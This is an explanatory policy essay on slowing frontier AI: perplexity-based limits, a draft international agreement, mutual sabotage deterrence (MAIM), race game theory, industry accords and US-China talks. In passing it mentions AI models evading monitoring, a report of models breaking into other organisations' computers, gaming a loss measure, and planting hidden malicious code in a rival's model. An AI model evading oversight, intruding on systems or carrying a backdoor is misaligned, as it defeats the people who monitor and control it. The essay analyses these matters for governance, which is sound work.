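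In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a third measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a document and, at each step, gives the word that actually comes next a 10% chance. Its perplexity is 10, as if it were always guessing among ten equally likely words. A model that gives the right word a 12.5% chance has a perplexity of 8. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, which they call loss:

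loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ), and perplexity = e^loss

Here p₁ is the chance the model gave to the correct first word, p₂ the chance it gave to the correct second word, and so on. (Real models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.) A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, and a loss of 2.08 to a perplexity of 8.

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on this and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

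A limit on perplexity would solve part of the problem of falling thresholds. If somebody finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, a compute limit goes out of date, but a perplexity limit still stops the model at the same point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but thought it much better than compute alone for this reason.

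Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own curve and explaining why loss would make a poor limit on its own, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, even though GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, which should mean that it was the stronger model. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

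He also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could train a model so that its loss looks worse without making it less capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's further concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

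These objections are strong, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much the first one matters. It compares open-weight reasoning models whose underlying models had the same perplexity. Over time, their abilities still improved about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that also held for frontier companies under a limit, an ability two years away would arrive in a little under four years. Ivanov isn't sure it would. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

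Checking perplexity would also require more access than counting chips, and satellites couldn't provide it. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves are comparable, because the companies measure loss on different data and in different units. To apply a common limit, inspectors would have to run every company's model on the same secret text before the model underwent reinforcement learning.

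Kaplan recommends tracking not only loss but also a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The company plans to give outside evaluators enough access to check such numbers. Checking several measures this way would be more informative than relying on any single one, but it would work only for companies that let evaluators in. Governments would still have to look for chips to find hidden projects.

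### When somebody breaks the agreement

If a government suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The country being inspected would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year. But each inspection would need the consent of the whole executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

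Unlike the Baruch Plan, the draft gives both powers a veto, which should make it easier for them to accept but harder to enforce against them. Each power would still have its own spies and satellites, and all the technical body's data. Refusing an inspection would look very suspicious, and the other side could leave the agreement in response.

The draft's responses begin with sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. If those failed or there was no time for them, any member could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Countries that never joined could be targets too. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike. A small country with few allies might keep that promise, but it is hard to believe that the United States or China would keep it after an attack on its own soil.

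A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. North Korea's exit from the NPT shows how little such terms may achieve, so Scher and colleagues suggest stronger precautions that governments could add. For example, America and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. This would require tamper-proof hardware that isn't ready yet.

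The agreement would also leave most of the world's AI chips intact. A country that expelled the inspectors and kept 100,000 H100s could match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra in about 110 days. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to leave the chips intact so people could keep using existing AI, but other governments might then have only a few months to stop a country that broke the agreement.

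## Is it easier to sabotage an AI project than to build one?

The draft agreement keeps strikes on data centres as a last resort against cheats. An earlier proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), relied on threats of sabotage before any agreement existed. It came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They predict that the United States and China would each disable the other's attempt to build superintelligence, and that this prospect could make both hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

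Sabotage looks cheap compared with construction. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3 billion, excluding buildings and power. A cruise missile costs roughly $2 million, so fifty would cost about 3% as much as the chips, and a cyberattack might cost less. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

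A single training run is easier to stop than to complete, because it needs working power, cooling, chips and software, and a saboteur has to disable only one of them. But the builder can start again, so how well sabotage works depends on how much each attack destroys and whether the attacker dares to repeat it.

### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a government would fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control could dominate everyone else, perhaps by finding a way to disable their nuclear weapons, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. So they expect governments to act before the project finishes.

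"Superintelligence Strategy" treats an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human researchers, as the main trigger for sabotage. The response would start with covert sabotage of training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down. A government has less reason to begin a project that it expects to lose before it can use the results.

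To make this less dangerous, they want governments to discuss in advance what they would not tolerate, and to build unfortified data centres far from cities. The threat should also give each side leverage to demand inspections, which could gradually replace spying. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. They hope that MAIM would delay superintelligence for "some years" while governments arrange something more stable.

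The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the cold war standoff in which each side could respond to a nuclear attack with a devastating counterattack. MAIM differs because the attack comes before the rival has the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why the attack would have to come early. Suppose a country is considering a nuclear first strike that has a probability π of disarming its enemy. Success brings a prize V, failure brings destruction D, and the attempt costs I either way. Striking pays only if the prize is larger than

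V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If π is 80% and I is negligible, the prize has to be worth at least a quarter of the destruction to justify war. If war becomes ten times as destructive, the prize has to be ten times as large, so fear of destruction helps deter war. In the model's race to AGI, D drops out because the loser can't retaliate against the dominant winner, and a country that waits doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore doesn't discourage the leader, and a rival that wants to stop the leader has to do so before the leader wins.

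### Could a rival see the decisive step in time?

A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI progress can come in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a salami-slicing problem. David Abecassis, who later helped write the draft agreement, makes the same objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He expects AI's usefulness to AI researchers to increase smoothly, and thinks a government that waits for full automation of their work before acting is waiting until the last possible moment.

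Events since then support him. Amodei says AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, yet no month stands out as the time when a rival should have attacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would be enough time to disrupt the recursion. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

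A vague threat can deter. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down, and the argument would then be about who did it and how to respond. With AI, a government might have to decide whether to attack while its own analysts disagreed about whether anything had happened.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways such decisions could go wrong. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

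False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose an intelligence agency assesses 100 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. The agency recognises a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly raises the alarm over 10% of the harmless projects. It should expect about ten false alarms and at most one real one, so if a government attacked after every alarm, more than 90% of its attacks would be on harmless projects.

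Inspections would reduce these errors, but Abecassis argues that the plan for getting them is circular. Governments are supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack projects that cross a line, but without inspections they can't tell which projects have crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ambiguous threats and clarify them through talks and, if necessary, small attacks. That might work if both sides read the early attacks as warnings. Arnold points out another problem with using spies, which is that the secrets that show how close a project is to superintelligence can also help the spies' own country get there first.

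Abecassis would set the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Satellites and sales records can reveal both, as the draft agreement assumes. But a government would then have to threaten attacks over data centres that may be doing nothing dangerous, and the world would wait longer for useful AI.

### What would survive an attack?

Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the model if the developer keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere. Developers can also go back to the last version they saved before an attack, and Abecassis notes that they watch a model's performance so closely during pretraining that they would probably notice interference. But running thousands of AI researchers takes a great many chips, so an attack on hardware could stop recursive self-improvement even if all the weights survived.

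The attack would have to destroy most of the hardware. Abecassis cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. If an attack disabled the same share of a data centre's chips, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days on the remaining chips.

Better methods would also make up for lost hardware. The table shows how long it would take, without replacement chips, for the surviving chips to match what the full set could do on the day of the attack.

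| Share of chips destroyed | Methods improve sixfold a year | Threefold | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 24 days | 39 days | 2 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 25 months | 40 months |
| 99% | 31 months | 50 months | 80 months |

The real delay could be longer, because researchers need chips to find better methods, but it could be shorter if the developer bought or borrowed more chips. Borrowing is a serious possibility in the United States, where several companies own enormous clusters and the government could move a project from one to another. An attacker might have to hit nearly all of those clusters. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

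A government that feared an attack could also spread training across many sites or put data centres in bunkers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this would take so much time and money that the project would become less competitive, and that fortifying it would reveal the government's intentions. Both points seem right for the next few years, but a government that expects superintelligence to decide its future would probably accept these drawbacks.

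Two forms of sabotage don't require destroying anything. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to use the model for military work. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing a rival's weights also counts as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft does narrow the gap, which makes it harder for one country to dominate the other, but it also makes loss of control more likely, because two countries then have the dangerous model.

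Cheap, deniable methods of sabotage may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what happens if AI makes projects very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. Governments could then only threaten missile strikes and could no longer give a small warning.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

Most of the precedents for sabotage involve weaker targets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which says mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, cites cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and Allied sabotage of Germany's programme in the Second World War. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

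In 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". If policymakers were that complacent, MAIM would fail without a war.

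American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data centres are attractive targets for sabotage and military attack because the AI systems they house increasingly manage critical work. Because that work depends on the data centres, an attacker would also find it harder to persuade anyone that it had struck only a research project.

Even a credible threat to sabotage a project may not persuade a country to halt it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a country that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on. This overstates the loss from halting, because a company that stops developing new models can still sell the ones it has, which it couldn't do if its data centre had been destroyed. But if the prize is world domination, the difference may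 be too small to matter. The attacker would then have to threaten something besides the project, such as other industries or military bases, which would make war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja think many of these complaints are about the AI race itself. They say poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack each other even if nobody had written about MAIM, and that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might even prefer preventive war. This defends MAIM as a prediction, but MAIM as advice needs further defence, because they also want governments to keep their projects vulnerable and the world to become more accepting of sabotage. A commenter in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, objected that it presented things its authors wanted as inevitable.

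Delaney puts numbers on the prediction, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then attack effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. These multiply to about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But he counts an attack as effective only if it delays American AI by six months, so on his figures the chance of such a delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The difference, about 17%, is the chance that China's attacks cause the delay and the United States refuses to back down, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

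### Hiding the target or leaving it exposed

Researchers at RAND have been developing nearly the opposite approach in 2026. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that offers total dominance, and he sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders think otherwise. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, while hiding, dispersing and defending their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing rivals that it won't acquire the power to dominate them.

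Resilience is the safer choice if AI arrives gradually, because neither side needs to strike first. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a lead of a few months into dominance, resilience protects the project that most needs to be stopped. It also gets in the way of an agreement, because hiding a data centre from missiles also hides it from inspectors.

MAIM has the reverse problem, because a project that a rival government can watch and damage is also easier for criminals to rob. Delaney observes that someone who favours MAIM should want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. A thief who stole the model weights could give the capability to groups that threats between Washington and Beijing would not restrain.

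Sabotage helps least against those groups. As methods improve, a few servers may be enough for work that takes a large data centre today. An attacker would then have to find each small group that had them, probably in a country it had no dispute with. Police with a warrant would be more effective than missiles, but only where the local government had agreed to forbid the work.

Sabotage against a large project has to continue for as long as the project does. If superintelligence needs two more years of work and a rival's attacks set the project back four months in every twelve, it arrives after three years. To prevent it entirely, the attacks would have to destroy progress as fast as the project made it. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China routinely and covertly sabotaged each other's AI, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game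 in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

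## Can competing companies and governments agree to slow down?

Repeated sabotage would leave the United States and China with slower AI progress and a higher risk of war. They could slow progress with less risk by agreeing to do so, and competing companies could make a similar agreement. But each party would have to hold back even though a rival might not.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each race or go slowly, and the AI market is worth 100. If they make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. But if either races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows what A can expect on average.

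| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff if the chance of catastrophe is 10% | A's payoff if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 50 | 50 |
| Race | Slow | 72 | 40 |
| Slow | Race | 18 | 10 |
| Race | Race | 45 | 25 |

When the chance of catastrophe is 10%, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 72 instead of 50 if B goes slowly, and 45 instead of 18 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 45 each, although each would have got 50 if both had gone slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it because each company would gain by breaking its promise.

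At 50%, racing against a slow rival brings A only 40, so A would rather go slowly if B does, but would still rather race if B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each player prefers to go slowly if it is sure the other will, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

With these payoffs, the dilemma becomes an assurance game when the chance of catastrophe passes 37.5%. If the companies count a catastrophe as −100 rather than zero, because it would kill people as well as ruin the companies, the threshold falls to about 17%. Two executives who expect the same profits can therefore disagree about which game they are playing if they differ on how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be.

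Whether competitors slow down depends on how dangerous they believe the technology is, even if they are wrong. If company A puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and company B puts it at 10%, B will race whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too, despite being more worried.

Even two worried companies need some confidence in each other. In the 50% column, A should go slowly only if it is at least 60% sure that B will too. If the chance of catastrophe were 90%, A would need to be only about 7% sure, because racing would gain it so little. Restraint is harder with more rivals. At least ten organisations can train models near the frontier, and if any of A's nine rivals could spoil the arrangement by racing, A would have to be nearly 95% sure that each one would go slowly, even in the 50% case.

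Governments may mind falling behind more than companies do. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If A values being left behind at −50 instead of 10, it has to be about 88% sure that B will slow down before it does so itself, even with a 50% chance of catastrophe. A government that believes what Bessent said would need very good evidence that China was slowing down too.

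Even in the prisoner's dilemma, restraint can be the better choice if the game is repeated. A company that races while its rival goes slowly gains 22 in that round. If the rival then races in every later round, the first company loses 5 a round and is worse off after five of them. This works only if no single round is decisive, because a company that expects its next model to decide the contest has no reason to fear retaliation later.

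### Amodei's plan

Amodei begins his September essay with the problem of confidence. He wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and the evaluators have since started work.

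His second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He says some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. The third step is for democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can, given how hard it is to check compliance. The steps don't have to come in that order.

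Amodei thinks that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the time to learn much about controlling stronger models. The models of that year were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

In November he moved from voluntary steps to law. Amodei outlined legislation with five elements:

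- companies assess the risks of their models
- they test the models and submit to audits
- they admit embedded evaluators
- speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people
- the law paces the frontier as a whole

Only the last two would limit what AI can do. Governments and rivals would learn more about what a company is doing from the first three, which might make them more willing to accept a limit.

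He still rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers couldn't build it safely. The first reason assumes that authoritarian states would carry on during a pause, which an agreement would have to prevent. The other two are reasons for not wanting a pause, and they don't show that arranging one is impossible.

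Amodei also describes a way of changing the payoffs, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. This is plausible when adopting the practice would hurt a company much less than losing good engineers. Slowing down would hurt far more, because the company would lose sales to whoever releases the better model. Amodei admits that Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field.

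### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers today's frontier models rather than machines that outperform people at everything. It uses the term "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes "artificial intelligence", and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead.

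Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it follows its developer's intentions, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are supposed to stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
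2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. No one from Amazon or any Chinese company signed.

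None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may improve it. The Accord also creates no legal duties, although it says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

People who signed or promoted the Accord disagree about what it achieved. Amodei calls it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks says the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The vice president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

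The Accord could still help with a later agreement. After a year inside five competing developers, outside auditors would know what each one does and could say whether it was keeping to a limit. But they would be auditing controls that each company designs for itself, and a company that ignored them would face embarrassment rather than a fine. Embarrassment would take very little off the 72 that a lone racer expects in the payoff table.

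### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI became a regular subject of these meetings, but the commitments have been small.

The September statements from the US and Chinese governments are almost identical. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council described the same dialogue and channel but kept the word "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, and neither mentions a limit on training, chips or capabilities.

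The incident channel could still be useful. Suppose a swarm of AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese computers. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the American government was behind it. A direct line would let American officials explain, though this would help only if Chinese officials believed them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

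In a speech before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue would cover ways to test advanced AI models before release and to keep human judgment in command. He expected the two countries to go on competing (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, ChinaTechNews, 2026).

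The clearest result from Shenzhen is that the two presidents agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an inspector can't see whether an officer thought about an AI's recommendation or merely clicked "approve".

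BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It adds that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Since Trump uses that term for all AI, they may have been discussing anything from chatbots to existential risk.

The table separates the steps that would hold back capabilities from those that only add checks or rules about use.

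| Step | Who has taken it | Would it hold back what AI can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | No, they observe and report |
| White House Accord | Five AI developers and Nvidia | No, it asks for controls, audits and board oversight |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments | No, they exchange information |
| Humans in military decisions | Both governments, by Bessent's account | No, it concerns use |
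| Speed limits and pacing by law | Nobody yet | Yes, if a legislature adopted them |
| Delay in training the next model | Anthropic | Yes, for at least six weeks |

### What China says it wants

Chinese leaders sound more willing than Trump to accept international rules. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, already said that AI should always remain under human control.

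The same document opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the supply of AI technology, evidently referring to American chip controls. This opposition is the main obstacle to Amodei's third step, because he wants to coordinate with China while keeping those controls. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen summit, BigGo Finance reports. The dispute remained unresolved after the summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test US-China relations.

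Chinese commentators also doubt American motives. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, state media and others said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. They expected the Americans to tighten controls on Chinese AI further. Some American officials assume that China favours rules because it is behind. Each side can therefore read the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness and a reason not to slow down.

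Institutions close to Chinese policymakers are more hopeful. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the May meeting made the handling of AI more pragmatic. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News).

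Some Chinese scientists go much further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several colleagues joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This red line is similar to Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Yao also signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it.

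These statements show that some people in both countries hold the belief needed for an assurance game, but not that either government does. China's leaders could sincerely want human control over AI and still think the danger too small to justify slowing down. A freeze might also leave China permanently in second place, which is what the Soviet Union feared from the Baruch Plan.

### What one company's delay achieves

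Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is the only step so far that directly holds back a frontier model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days.

A rough calculation shows why delaying one company by six weeks could delay a dangerous capability by much less. Suppose three companies are equally likely to reach the capability first. Delaying one of them by 42 days makes no difference in the two cases out of three where another company was going to be first. In the remaining case, it delays the capability by 42 days or until the runner-up reaches it, whichever is sooner. The average delay is therefore at most 14 days.

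Anthropic has also kept doing smaller-scale research, so it may recover some of the lost time when training starts. If it recovers five of the six weeks, the average delay falls to a little over two days. But if all three companies lost the full six weeks, the capability would arrive six weeks later. On these assumptions, a delay that all three share postpones the capability at least three times as long as the same delay by one company, and usually longer.

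The estimate of 2 to 3 days comes from a model of AI progress, and nobody can check it against a world in which Anthropic didn't wait. It also doesn't include the delay's effect on what other people believe. A company shows its rivals its intentions more convincingly by giving up something valuable than by publishing an essay. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits in the same month. If Anthropic's example makes such a limit even slightly more likely, that could matter more than the days it gained directly.

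A six-week delay is a weak signal, though. A company can be delayed that long because a building isn't ready or a training run fails, and Anthropic will presumably use the time to make a better product. A rival would learn more if Anthropic kept its next model off the market for six months while customers left.

### Would slowing down help China?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that Chinese companies would use it to catch up. Moonshot's best open-weight model trailed Anthropic by only 64 days, and six weeks is about two thirds of that. Anyone who thinks the Chinese government would use superintelligence to dominate other countries has good reason to worry about losing such a small lead.

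The size of a lead also limits how much time a one-sided slowdown can gain. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their pace by half while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up in a year, and by then the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. A sharper slowdown would use up the lead sooner, but the time gained when the Chinese companies caught up would still equal the original lead.

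Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, but no recent estimate puts the American lead close to a year. American companies can't slow down that much on their own without letting China pass them. China would have to slow down too, or chip controls would have to widen the lead a great deal.

The objection still overstates the case against a modest slowdown, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American ones and would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down. China also has far fewer AI chips. Nobody has a good estimate of how much these two factors would slow Chinese developers, but if those developers slowed down at all, the time gained would be longer than the American lead.

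The danger of a Chinese lead also depends on how hard a superintelligence would be to control. If neither country could control one, it would matter little which country built it. If Americans could control one easily, they would have no reason to wait. The worry about China is strongest between these extremes, where careful developers would probably keep control, careless ones would probably lose it, and the people comparing the two countries think Chinese developers would be the careless ones.

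### Should companies set the pace?

Competitors who agree to slow down may also break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

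The subscribers' case may be weak if their only evidence is public statements. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, but it lets a company decide on its own to slow down, even if its rivals then do the same. Courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a new law. A private contract between OpenAI and Anthropic to postpone their next models would be much riskier.

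A safety motive might not make such a contract legal. In the 1970s an American engineers' society banned competitive bidding among its members, and defended the ban by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a professional body couldn't override that decision on the grounds that competition was dangerous.

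There is good reason for this strictness. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that would reduce pollution. The companies settled without admitting they had done so. An agreement among competitors to delay a technology can protect the public, or it can spare the companies from spending money on something the public needs, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which.

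The AI companies' finances add to the doubt. According to Basu, the news on the day the companies signed the Accord included a leaked Anthropic prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

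The companies' warnings may still be sincere, but the people choosing the pace have a great deal of money at stake. A market leader might welcome a limit that stops smaller rivals from catching up, and a company that has fallen behind might welcome one that gives it time to catch up. Amodei himself says that society must have a say in how people use the technology.

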